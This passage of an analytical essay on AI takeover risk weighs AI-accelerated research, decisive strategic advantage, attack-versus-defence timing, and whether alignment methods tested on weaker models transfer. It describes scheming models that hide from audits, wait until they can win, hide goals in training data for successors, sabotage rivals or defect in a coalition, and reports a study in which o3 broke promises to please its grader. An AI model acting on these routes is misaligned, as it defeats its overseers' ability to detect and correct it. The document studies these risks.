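Three weeks is a small gap at today's pace. If ability doubles every four months, the unreleased model would be about 13% more capable than the one outsiders could test. If ability doubled every two weeks, it would be almost three times as capable. The gap in use may be larger, because companies can run their models on far more hardware than ordinary customers can. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, puts the difference at roughly 10,000 times.

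### AI that speeds up AI research

If the doubling time fell from four months to two weeks, progress would be more than eight times as fast. The most likely cause would be an intelligence explosion, and there is now some evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), investigators spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing about fifteen of its staff.

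METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the company's index suggests progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's investigators guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they are confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and that they found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from increasing over the next year.

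If the overall pace of AI progress has doubled, AI must be helping researchers by much more than a factor of two, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from more computing power and better methods. If each used to contribute half, and the growth in computing power hasn't changed, progress in methods has to triple for the total to double.

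Finding methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model where these matter equally, tripling the rate of discovery without extra computing power takes nine times (three squared) as much work. Cotra allows for four to nine times, then raises her estimate to about ten because the easy discoveries run out sooner. Anthropic's staff have informally reported that their own speed-up is about twelvefold.

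Doubling the pace would cut a four-month doubling time to two months and raise growth over three months from a factor of 1.7 to 2.8, still far below 90. But better AI should speed up research further, and Cotra says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

The forecasters at the AI Futures Project changed their minds because of this report. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) had estimated that measurable progress was at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7, a speed-up that came five months earlier than in the scenario. Three months before the update, the chance of this had been less than 4% even under the settings of their most bullish author.

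They now expect that an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers will arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Their methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. They also give a 35–65% chance that AIs will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If they are right, AI capabilities may soon grow fast enough to produce large jumps even if no single model breaks the trend.

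It's hard to know how far to trust this evidence. Most of the forecasts rely on one investigation of one company, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. The tasks are also well defined, and one would expect AI to perform best on tasks of that kind.

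AI looks less impressive in the companies' ordinary research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own use of AI. The extrapolated length of tasks that AIs can complete with 80% reliability is 33 times what OpenAI reports and 41 times what Google reports. The gap widened between June and October. This weakens the case that one company's AIs are about to get far ahead of everyone else. But research could still speed up a good deal if AIs did only the shorter tasks.

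The same reports show how hard it is to tell when a smooth rise has crossed a threshold. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agree that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but they think it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Another Anthropic threshold, for "dramatic acceleration", involves progress twice as fast as before AI contributed much. In November the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, while Cotra thought it already had. Specialists couldn't agree on whether Anthropic's AIs had crossed these thresholds even though the company had defined both in advance and had all the data, and nobody has written such a definition for the ability to defeat humanity.

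## Could one system overpower everyone else, rival AIs included?

No test score could define when an AI becomes able to defeat humanity, because that also depends on who is defending. In her comments on Harms's reply, Clara Collier calls taking over the world "a two-place function" and says it makes no sense to name an IQ at which an AI could do it. An AI that could have beaten the world of 2020 might lose to a world in which banks, armies and hospitals defend themselves with AIs almost as capable.

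The single-moment reading assumes that one AI will gain a unilateral decisive strategic advantage (DSA), meaning it could overpower everyone else, including rival AIs, without help from other AIs. How likely this is depends on how far ahead the leading AI is, how much of an advantage that lead gives it, and how quickly it can turn ability into power.

### Bostrom and the nuclear monopoly

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom asked whether the first project to build a superintelligence would get a decisive strategic advantage (DSA). His answer depends mostly on how long takeoff lasts compared with the gap between projects. If takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the first project will probably finish it before the second one starts. If it takes many years, several projects could go through it at the same time, and the followers would have time to copy the leader. For takeoffs of intermediate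 length, he thinks either outcome is possible.

Leads in past technology races have varied a lot. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did, but the United States launched its first satellite less than four months after Sputnik. A four-month lead would be ample if takeoff lasted a week, but might matter very little if it lasted ten years.

From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. Bostrom thinks it may have had a decisive military advantage, or been able to get one. It could have used that advantage to set up what he calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-maker at the top. One way would have been to build up its arsenal and threaten to bomb any country that started a nuclear programme. A gentler way would have been to give up its monopoly in return for an international body with sole control of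 nuclear weapons. The United States proposed something like this to the United Nations in 1946, in the Baruch Plan, but the Soviet Union refused.

A country can have something close to a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) for years and never use it. Bostrom expects less restraint from an AI. Governments hesitate partly because they aren't sure of winning, and partly because they need many people to go along, some of whom have scruples. An AI that only wants to maximize some outcome would have fewer reasons to hold back.

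The example also suggests how large a lead may have to be. America had a four-year lead in the most destructive weapon yet built, and it is still debatable whether this was decisive. At first America had only a handful of bombs, and the Soviet army was already in the middle of Europe.

### A winner without a sudden takeoff

Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that gradual progress, in which everybody moves forward together, does not rule out a DSA. By a soft takeoff he means something like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. In January 2021 he restated the argument more carefully in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, and then explained what was wrong with it.

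For much of history, a thirty-year lead in technology probably didn't allow one power to conquer all the others. From the Industrial Revolution onwards it plausibly did, because technology changed far more in thirty years. The faster technology advances, the shorter the lead a conqueror needs. If AI speeds up progress by another factor of 10 to 100, a lead of between about four months and three years would be equivalent to a thirty-year one. Companies quite often have leads of that size. If one AI developer had such a lead at the start of takeoff and kept it for a few years, it would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning it could overpower everyone else.

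The history is open to question. If the Germany of 1939 had landed in the Europe of 1910, its tanks and aircraft would have been far better than anyone else's, but it would have lost the foreign trade that kept them supplied, and its ability to make war might soon have collapsed. A leading AI company likewise depends for chips and electricity on an outside economy that is no more advanced than the one its rivals use.

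Kokotajlo instead traced his mistake to the idea that a company could keep its lead. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose the whole field discovers 100 useful ideas a year, and one company has 300 that nobody else knows. Its rivals need three years to find them, so it is three years ahead. If everyone then discovers ideas ten times faster, the company still has 300 secret ideas, but its lead shrinks from three years to less than four months.

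He compares this to two identical cars that speed up one after the other as they join a motorway. The distance between them grows, but if the first car was three seconds ahead on the ramp, it is still three seconds ahead at full speed. That is what happens if each company relies entirely on its own discoveries. But if the leader makes only 10% of the discoveries it uses and the rest are public, it is as if most of the acceleration came from a strong wind blowing on both cars, and the gap in seconds closes.

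On this view, keeping a three-year lead through a soft takeoff is almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years during the twentieth century. Kokotajlo told a commenter that the corrected argument leads "to something close to the opposite conclusion". When more developers share in the progress, it is harder for one of them to pull far ahead. But he made an exception for lopsided takeoffs, and thought a single company would probably gain a DSA if it did 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years.

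A reader of the review suggested that secrets might also become easier to keep, because research might speed up enormously while spying, leaks and job changes continued at their usual human pace. Kokotajlo agreed that this would matter but wasn't sure it would be enough to preserve the leader's advantage. He did predict that a decisive strategic advantage was "probably" more likely this time than in earlier periods of rapid change.

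AI companies have secrets that they think are worth keeping. When METR published its assessment of Anthropic's research in November 2026, Anthropic said it had redacted "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Outsiders can't tell from this whether these secrets would speed up a rival by a week or a year.

### What a six-month lead is worth

The formula for the step between two successive models also gives the capability gap between two developers. If capability doubles every four months, a six-month lead is one and a half doublings, which makes the leader about 2.8 times as capable as its rival. If it doubles every two weeks, the same lead is thirteen doublings, which makes the leader about 8,000 times as capable.

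Kokotajlo's correction suggests a second way to do the calculation. If the leader's advantage is a fixed stock of secret ideas and everyone speeds up together, its lead time shrinks at the same rate as the doubling time.

| Doubling time | If the lead stays at six months | If the lead shrinks as everyone speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.8 times | 2.8 times (lead of 6 months) |
| 2 months | 8 times | 2.8 times (lead of 3 months) |
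| 1 month | 64 times | 2.8 times (lead of 6 weeks) |
| 2 weeks | 8,000 times | 2.8 times (lead of 3 weeks) |

So fast progress doesn't by itself put anyone far ahead. The factor of 8,000 requires the rival to stay six months behind while the pace goes up almost ninefold. That could happen if each company made its own discoveries and kept them secret. It could also happen if only the leader sped up, because its AIs were the first good enough to take over the research. Six months later, the rival would have reached the level the leader was at when it sped up, and the leader would have had thirteen doublings since then.

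In either case, the leader's doubling time has to become much shorter than its lead. Some early writers on AI assumed it would, because a machine mind would run at the speed of a computer chip, billions of steps per second. Today's models produce at most a few thousand words or word-fragments per second, and training a new one takes perhaps three to six months. A company with a six-month lead could finish only one or two rounds of training in that time. It could improve the software around the model much faster, including the model's tools, its memory and the way its copies divide up work. An AI might also learn new skills without a new round of training. No one knows how far such improvements could go.

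The returns to self-improvement also must not diminish. The table assumes that ability keeps doubling at a steady rate, which happens only if doubling an AI's ability also doubles its speed of progress. If doubling its ability instead multiplies that speed by only about 1.4 (the square root of two), ability grows with the square of the time since the process began. A leader twelve months in is then four times as capable as a rival six months in, because 12² is four times 6². Two years later, at 36 months against 30, the leader is only about 1.4 times as capable, though still six months ahead.

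The evidence on returns is mixed. Under the scaling laws, each equal improvement takes a larger increase in computing power than the last. AI research has also needed ever more people and chips to keep up its pace, which suggests diminishing returns. But computer chips improved exponentially for decades while the number of people designing them grew far more slowly.

METR found that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, which shows that returns haven't collapsed so far. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that Anthropic gave the public a slightly different account from the one it gave METR. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of its report, it also put its central estimate just below two and called this more likely too high than too low, but added that the true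 figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. But a single doubling in speed can't show whether the next one will be easier or harder.

### How far ahead the leaders are

The real gaps look much smaller than the large numbers in the table. At the start of 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. If ability doubles every four months, a seven-month gap is a factor of about 3.4, and a fourteen-month gap is a factor of about 11. Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, so a leader's potential rivals include every government and company with enough chips.

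The gaps among the leading American companies are harder to see from outside, because each may have better models than it has released. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. According to a machine-generated summary, URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, none of those models was significantly ahead of the best publicly documented ones as of 19 May. This limits how much capability any of the four was hiding in March, but it doesn't show how far apart they were, because a company could have announced a model better than its secret one by May.

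Figures from the summer suggest that Anthropic had an internal model modestly ahead of those it had announced. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the models the company had on 15 July. The strongest was an internal model, called Model 2 in the report, which Anthropic judged slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5 but weaker in some areas. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, estimates the difference at about a month of progress on one index. At a four-month doubling time, a month of progress is a gain of about 19%.

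No developer with a lead like that could overpower everyone else through better models alone. But these figures come from a period when companies made most of their money by selling access to their models, which gave them a good reason to release the best ones. A company whose AIs became excellent at research might prefer to keep them for itself. Its released models would then become a less and less reliable measure of its lead.

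A leader can also turn its lead into money and computing power. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an exchange about this between the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Calvin's complaints included deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy internal spending on speeding up AI research, and a remark from the company that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei called the spending ordinary business and defended staying at the frontier, arguing that a company there has much more influence over its competitors' safety standards. If every leading company reasons like this, the race will stay close, which makes a unilateral DSA less likely but leaves each company less time for safety.

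### Attack time, defence time and lag

How large a lead has to be also depends on what the leader would do with it. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein built a simple model of this for two AIs that both seek power. The first AI prepares an attack that would permanently disempower any rival without a defence. The second arrives later and prepares a defence. The first AI ends up alone if:

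attack time < lag + defence time

If the rival is 30 days behind the leader and needs a week to prepare its defence, any attack the leader can prepare in less than 37 days will succeed. An attack that takes two months gives the rival time to get its defence ready, and both survive.

The duration of takeoff doesn't appear in the formula. If takeoff takes both AIs equally long, it delays the attack and the defence by the same amount. A ten-year takeoff could still end with one winner if the second AI was a year behind and the attack took a month. This agrees with what Kokotajlo originally set out to show, although a year's lead might be hard to keep for that long.

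Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also show how to account for uncertainty in the figures. In one example, the lag is around 15 days, the attack takes around 30 and the defence around 3, each give or take a few days. The chance that one AI ends up alone is then about 0.3%. With a lag of around 60 days, an attack that takes 6 and a defence that takes 3, that outcome is practically certain. These figures are illustrative, but they show that the outcome is sensitive to quantities nobody has measured.

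They think the balance may favour the attacker, at least in hacking. If attacker and defender each have enough resources to find one flaw in the defender's software, they will probably find different ones, leaving the attacker with a flaw that the defender missed. The defender may gain the advantage when both sides invest heavily, because a defender that can find and repair nearly every flaw leaves little to attack.

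The simple version of the model may also underestimate defenders. It assumes defence starts only once the second powerful AI has arrived, but people can prepare with weaker AIs long before that. For example, a hospital can use an ordinary coding model to repair its software without waiting for a rival superintelligence. The formula also omits the risk that a failed attack would expose the leader.

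### Turning ability into power

Defeating everyone would be a much bigger project than breaking into one company. An AI might try to get rich, buy up the world's chips and hire its rivals' best staff. It might also win influence over governments and have them ban its competitors. Both approaches would probably take years, and even a very capable AI would have to wait for elections. An AI with a lead of only a month or two would need faster methods.

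Hacking is the most obvious method. An AI inside a rival's computers could delete the rival's models, or introduce small errors into the training code so that the next model was disappointing and nobody knew why. Such sabotage wouldn't defeat humanity, but it would extend the leader's advantage and give it time for slower methods. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July shows that AIs can already get into another AI company's systems, but those agents were far from able to stop one rival developer, let alone all of them at once.

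A biological attack might take weeks or months, or longer if Collier is right that it would need many slow experiments. She thinks it at least very plausible that existing data would be too sparse, or computer simulations too inaccurate, for an AI to skip the experiments. If the AI needed ten rounds of three weeks each, they would take about seven months however fast it thought. Collier also suspects that there are limits to persuading people and predicting their behavior that extra intelligence wouldn't remove.

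She expects a wide range of ability in which AIs outperform human experts but can't take over single-handedly. The outcome in that range depends on how people respond, including people with AIs to help them.

Delays of this kind affect both sides. People facing an engineered disease would need real experiments to develop a vaccine and factories to make it. But only the attacker has to work in secret. An AI that needs a laboratory has to get people to run the lab by tricking, paying or threatening them, and any of them could reveal the plan.

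Kokotajlo thinks this way of posing the problem overlooks a more common route to power, in which a small group gains control of a large one from the inside. In his 2021 review, he reports Paul Christiano's view that a major country could plausibly pull ahead of the others and win a war easily, but that a company couldn't. Kokotajlo was imagining a company that uses advanced technology to take over the American government through lobbying, activism and "some skullduggery", rather than one that goes to war with the United States. He usually assumed that AIs had already taken over the company.

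If he is right, the AI only needs to be better than people at gaining influence over an organisation that is already stronger than everyone else put together. But such influence usually builds up gradually while people compete for it, so there might be no single day on which the AI became able to win. By 2021 Kokotajlo had largely stopped thinking about decisive strategic advantages and preferred to think about points of no return. People could pass one of those well before any AI was able to take over, for example by coming to depend on AIs that they could no longer replace.

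### Defenders with AIs of their own

Even a leader that could beat any single rival might lose to all of them together. Suppose there are four rivals and the leader is 2.8 times as strong as each one. If strengths simply add up, which is a crude assumption, the four have a combined strength of 4 against the leader's 2.8. In multiplayer strategy games, whoever is ahead tends to grow faster, because land brings soldiers who can take more land, so the other players gang up on the leader before it is too late. If the leader were 8,000 times as strong as each rival, a coalition of four would make no difference.

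Rivals can act as a check in this way only if they notice in time, which gives the leader a reason to look weaker than it is. They also need AIs that are willing to fight on their side. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that people are generally safer with many powerful AIs than with one. In their example, each new AI has a 10% chance of being aligned. If a single AI takes over, humanity has a 10% chance of a good outcome, but if there are a great many, about a tenth of them will be aligned and can bargain or fight for humans.

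If each of ten AIs has an independent 10% chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one is aligned is 65%. But if all ten companies use similar methods and have the same blind spot, the chance may be little better than 10%. A shared blind spot is plausible because companies copy one another's training methods and sometimes train on text written by their competitors' models. An AI guarding a hospital's computers might then fail in the same circumstances as the AI attacking them.

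The defending AIs might also change sides. In his replies to comments on the 2021 review, Kokotajlo describes the scenario he had come to worry about most, in which powerful AIs decide it is time to defect, form a new coalition and launch something like a coup. In Carlsmith's terms, this would be a coordination DSA. No single AI would need to overpower the others, and the balance of power between companies would not protect anyone.

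Or the AIs might fight each other. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein warn that humanity could become a "civilian casualty" of a long conflict between them, even if many of the AIs were aligned. They still think having many AIs is the better option overall.

Defences that would stop a misaligned leading AI from disabling its rivals would also stop an aligned one from disabling a misaligned rival. A world where no AI can overpower the others is safer from the first misaligned AI, but it has to keep coexisting with later ones.

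### What METR's October review implies

If no AI has a DSA yet, it would be useful to know why. Anthropic's August report argues that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, for reasons concerning their capabilities, their goals and human safeguards. It says the models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", which roughly means being good at doing harmful things unnoticed. It also says they are "very unlikely" to have a severe and pervasive misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about. If they did, safeguards such as monitoring would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

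Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, give METR's opinion of this argument. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there was one. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

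If they are right, the first critical try had probably not happened by 15 July 2026, at least with Anthropic's models. This is reassuring about those models, but less so about later ones. In Carlsmith's terms, people were safe mostly because of what the AIs couldn't do, and developers are working hard to make AIs that can do more. If ability doubles every four months, Anthropic's best models would have become more than twice as capable between mid-July and early December, but the evidence that they were safe in July would not have improved at the same rate.

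The review is a limited measure of how close that try is. Jurkovic and colleagues call it relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the wider access that METR has since had for its study of research speed. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. The report lists its own limitations, including that the models might have stronger covert abilities than the company believes and that abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale".

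The review also concerns a lower level of ability than a unilateral DSA requires. An AI skilled at covert action could do terrible damage, for instance by sabotaging the safety research it was helping with, even if it couldn't defeat the rest of the world. AIs' limited ability could therefore stop protecting developers years, or only weeks, before any single AI could overpower everyone. The length of that interval depends partly on how well everyone else prepares. For example, a hospital that repairs its software raises the level of ability an attacker needs, even if nobody knows how close the best AI is to reaching it.

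## Do lessons from weaker systems hold for the first one that could win?

All three assumptions behind the single-moment reading could be too strong. The first AIs able to defeat humanity might be a mixed population that improved a little each month and never got far ahead of everyone else's AIs. People would still need those AIs not to take over, and would be relying on what they had learned from AIs that couldn't. Or one AI might jump ahead of all the others overnight, and its developers might be safe because the methods they had practised on weaker AIs also worked on it. So a lot depends on transfer, which is how well lessons from weaker AI systems hold for stronger ones.

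### Learning something or learning enough

In 2022, Christiano complained that Yudkowsky conflates having one critical try with learning nothing before it. His complaint concerned whether lessons from weaker systems carry over to that try. When the argument resumed in May 2026, one of Yudkowsky's defenders answered that Yudkowsky had only ever asked whether people would learn enough. The defender compared the objection to reminding a painter who wonders whether she will sell enough pictures to cover the rent that selling pictures brings in money.

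This seems a fair account of Yudkowsky's position, but it leaves him with more to prove. Another reader pointed out that the two sides then disagree about how much of what people learn from weaker systems will carry over, and that we can't work that out for AI from Yudkowsky's historical comparisons. One useful experiment would refute the claim that people can learn nothing. To judge whether they will learn enough, we need to know how hard alignment is and how different the first AI that could win will be from earlier ones.

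### Small steps across a gap

Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, thinks each AI will be much like the last. In the comments under *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, a reader asked whether he expected work on problems such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules, to help with the separate problem of an AI that tries to take over once it is smart enough. Barak replied that he pictured a long series of problems in which people use the earlier ones to prepare for the next, so nobody would have to go straight from stopping drug recipes to stopping a takeover.

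Yudkowsky's answer was that continuous motion "does not change the need to generalize" from failures that people survive to one that they wouldn't.

One commenter agreed that weaker systems differ from the first one that could win, but thought the two might be similar in the ways that matter, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia. A laptop does, but a hair dryer made only for America's 120 volts will probably burn out on Australia's 230, even if it worked well at home. To predict whether lessons from weaker AI systems will hold, we would need to know which differences matter, and nobody has a complete list.

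Small steps can also add up. If a method for detecting misalignment lost a tenth of its effectiveness with each new generation of AI, it would be only about half as effective after six generations. In Barak's picture, researchers would notice the loss and repair the method as they went.

Barak is less confident in current alignment methods than his critics sometimes assume. He wrote in the thread that they won't scale and that researchers need to develop new ones. But he doubts that a technique could work one day and fail completely after a single sixteen-hour run, as happens in the story of Sable. A commenter objected that things often go wrong with scale. For example, a model trained to get high scores may improve at first and then, with more training, learn to exploit flaws in the scoring. Barak agreed that this can happen but expects people to notice it.

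So his optimism depends mostly on measurement. The methods can fail again and again, as long as people notice in time to replace them.

Kokotajlo, who also commented, agreed that progress would be fairly continuous but expected it to be too fast for this. He would be more hopeful if he expected several incidents in which AIs took over a company's data centre, were caught and were shut down before any AI could win outright. People would then have several chances to learn how to control AIs that powerful. He doesn't expect any such incidents.

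### The incentive to wait

A more specific reason to doubt the measurements is that an AI that can't take over has little incentive to try, as Harms pointed out. Its good behaviour may therefore be weak evidence of how an AI that can take over would behave. In 2026, Yudkowsky compared such tests to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion, when even a thief might pay back the ten.

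Good behaviour is still some evidence that an AI isn't scheming, and how much depends on how often a scheming AI would slip up. Suppose researchers think there is a 20% chance that a model is scheming, and that an honest model would always pass their tests. A pass reduces the 20% to about 2% if a schemer would fail the tests nine times out of ten, but only to about 18% if it would fail one time in ten.

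Barak replies that current AIs "are not perfect at anything", including hiding. A commenter answers that an AI capable of moderate harm would hold off for now, because it would see that causing harm leads to closer supervision. It might instead pass its goals on to the next model through training data it helps to write, in text that looks harmless to a human reader.

The incentive argument applies only to AIs that have long-term goals and account for human oversight in their plans. A model that cheats whenever cheating helps it, or that lies out of habit, has no reason to wait until it can win. If most misaligned AIs are like that, Barak should be right that people will notice the problem in advance.

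Researchers could try to get patient AIs to act early by making them overconfident. A commenter under Barak's post gave an example in which an AI's chance of a successful takeover rises by one percentage point a day, and it will try once it thinks the chance is 23%. It would normally behave perfectly for 22 days and strike on the 23rd. If its developers can trick it into overestimating its chances by five points, it will strike on day 18, when its real chance is only 18%. They will probably stop it and can then study what it did.

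But the developers would face an 18% risk of takeover each time, and they would need to repeat the experiment. If three such experiments were independent, the chance that at least one ended in takeover would be about 45%. The developers also wouldn't know the AI's threshold for acting. If a very cautious AI waited until it believed it had a 99% chance of success, the same trick would make it act when its real chance was 94%. The commenter wasn't sure whether anyone could measure what an AI believes about its chances, or what developers should do with the AI once they had caught it.

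### Schemers that nobody can study

Greenblatt, the commenter who asked Barak to suppose that schemers were perfectly allied, broadly agreed that people will probably be able to study scheming in advance, but thought this could easily go badly. In his example, AIs above some level of ability, X, can reliably hide their scheming, but AIs can take over only at a much higher level, Y. Researchers can then study known schemers only below X, and their methods have to work all the way up to Y.

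Suppose a company releases a new generation every three months, schemers can hide from generation 4 onwards, and generation 9 is the first that could win:

| Generation | Can a schemer hide reliably? | Could it take over? | What researchers find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | No | No | Schemers, which they can catch and study |
| 4 to 8 | Yes | No | Models that all look honest, whether or not they are |
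| 9 | Yes | Yes | The same, until it acts |

If ability doubles every four months, generation 9 is about 23 times as capable as generation 3, the last in which anyone caught a schemer. If schemers couldn't hide until generation 8, researchers could study them up to generation 7, and generation 9 would be about 2.8 times as capable as the last generation they could study. Progress is equally smooth in both cases, but the gap is larger in the first because AIs learn to hide earlier.

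Results are also hard to interpret near X. When researchers change how they train a model and the signs of scheming disappear, they may have removed the scheming or only made the model better at hiding it, since near X even a slight improvement in hiding is enough to make the signs disappear.

Greenblatt called this scenario relatively pessimistic but "not totally implausible". Barak still expected experiments to produce useful insights, though he said one might be that the problem gets worse with scale and nobody has a good solution.

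X depends both on the AIs and on how good people are at catching them. Greenblatt, in *Iterated Development and Study of Schemers*, proposes a way to raise it. Researchers would start with AIs only just capable of scheming and deliberately train many of them to scheme in ways that make them easy to catch. They would use these AIs to improve their detection methods, then repeat the process on slightly stronger AIs with the improved methods. This is close to Barak's series of problems, except that researchers create the failures instead of waiting for them.

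Greenblatt compares the plan to a proof by induction, which shows that something holds for the first case and that each case leads to the next. The plan can fail at the start if nobody can reliably detect even weak schemers. It can fail later if a jump in ability stops the methods from carrying over to the next system, or if the methods get a little worse at each step, faster than researchers can repair them. *Iterated Development and Study of Schemers* attributes most of the difficulty to these later steps, because stronger schemers are harder to catch and stronger AIs cost more to experiment on. For example, reading a model's written reasoning may be enough to expose a weak schemer but probably not a powerful one. Greenblatt doesn't know how anyone could become very confident that the plan was working, though he thinks there would be a decent chance of seeing substantial warning signs if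 it failed.

### Bumpers

Sam Bowman, who works on alignment at Anthropic, was more hopeful in 2025. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* compares alignment to a child's first game of bowling, where bumpers along the gutters keep a badly aimed ball in the lane so that it hits at least a few pins. Bowman doubts that researchers will understand alignment well enough in time to aim accurately, but he thinks they can still catch a misaligned model before it does irreversible harm, and try again.

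The developers train a model and then audit it with many methods. They look for signs of bad intentions in its internal workings, read its written reasoning, and put it in situations designed to provoke misbehaviour. If they find a warning sign, they look for the cause, go back to an earlier stage of training, and change something. They repeat this until a model passes every check, then release it and keep monitoring it.

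Bowman hypothesizes that the process will probably end after a fairly small number of rounds, and that a model that gets through it is very likely to be aligned. No single method would be good enough, but he expects that half a dozen would be if a company built each of them to a high standard, because a scheming model would have to fool them all.

The second part depends on how often training produces an aligned model, which the audits can't measure. Suppose an aligned model always passes the audits and a misaligned one passes 2% of the time. If half of all training runs produce an aligned model, a developer who keeps retraining until one passes will end up with a misaligned model about 2% of the time. If only one run in twenty produces an aligned model, the same audits will leave the developer with a misaligned model about 28% of the time. So someone who thinks alignment is very hard can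 accept everything Bowman says about detection and still distrust a model that passes.

The audits may also get worse with use. Each time developers remove a warning sign and retrain, they may be selecting for a model that evades the audits. Bowman thinks it plausible that developers with a full set of excellent auditing methods could repeat the process thousands of times without much harm, but a handful of rounds could be too many with two or three methods and some bad luck.

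One of Barak's co-authors on a paper about scheming made a similar point in the thread. The co-author expects that, as models get better at recognising tests, the observed rate of misbehaviour will fall to zero and "it will seem like progress". This is a problem for anyone who, like another commenter, wants models to have close to zero failures on today's safety tests before companies build stronger ones.

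Bowman wrote that Anthropic had seen essentially no natural case of misalignment that thorough testing clearly couldn't have caught. That is encouraging about known misalignment, but the cases it had seen wouldn't include a model that was misaligned in a way no test could reveal.

In Greenblatt's terms, Bowman is betting that X is above the level of a human expert, but he doesn't claim that it is above Y. He expects both halves of his hypothesis to become doubtful for AIs far better than people at reasoning, since they might find ways around the audits that no human tester had thought of. He hopes that by then, trustworthy AIs at about human level will be doing much of the safety research. The plan therefore prepares for the first critical try indirectly, by producing AIs that can help with it. If an AI with only expert-level skills could already win, for example because it ran in a million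 copies, the audits themselves would have to be good enough.

Lessons also have to keep transferring after the first critical try, because more powerful AIs will probably follow. If the first AI that could win had a 5% chance of causing disaster and each successor had half the chance of the one before, the total chance would never exceed about 10%. If each successor's chance stayed at 5%, disaster would become almost certain as the number of AIs grew.

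### Models that learn to please the grader

In July 2026, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI published some of the best evidence so far on whether good behaviour in tests means what it seems to. Their paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, examines whether models do what their developers want or what the models think will get a high score. The two are normally impossible to tell apart, because graders mostly reward what developers want.

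To separate the grader's preferences from the developers' wishes, the researchers trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI leaders who value honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that the model could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. A model that cared only about its developers' wishes would follow the leaders in both cases.

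They ran this on saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from one long training run aimed at ability, with no safety training. An earlier version broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap had grown from 16 percentage points to 78.

The researchers also tested trivial preferences, such as one between two equivalent ways to write a loop. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader. When the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leaders, the results changed comparatively little during training. The models seem to have learned to follow the grader in particular, rather than becoming more suggestible in general. The ordinary version of a second model, gpt-oss-120b, shifted 33 points towards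 the grader's preference, while versions that other people had trained to cheat on tests shifted 86 points.

This supports the incentive argument, even though the late model had no secret plan for power, as far as anyone knows. Its honesty depended heavily on what it believed somebody would reward. An AI that could defeat humanity would no longer need to care about a human grader's opinion, so its good marks would be weak evidence of what it would do next. Penalising the bad behaviour may not help much either, because, as Højmark and colleagues point out, a model might learn only that graders dislike the behaviour in that particular setting.

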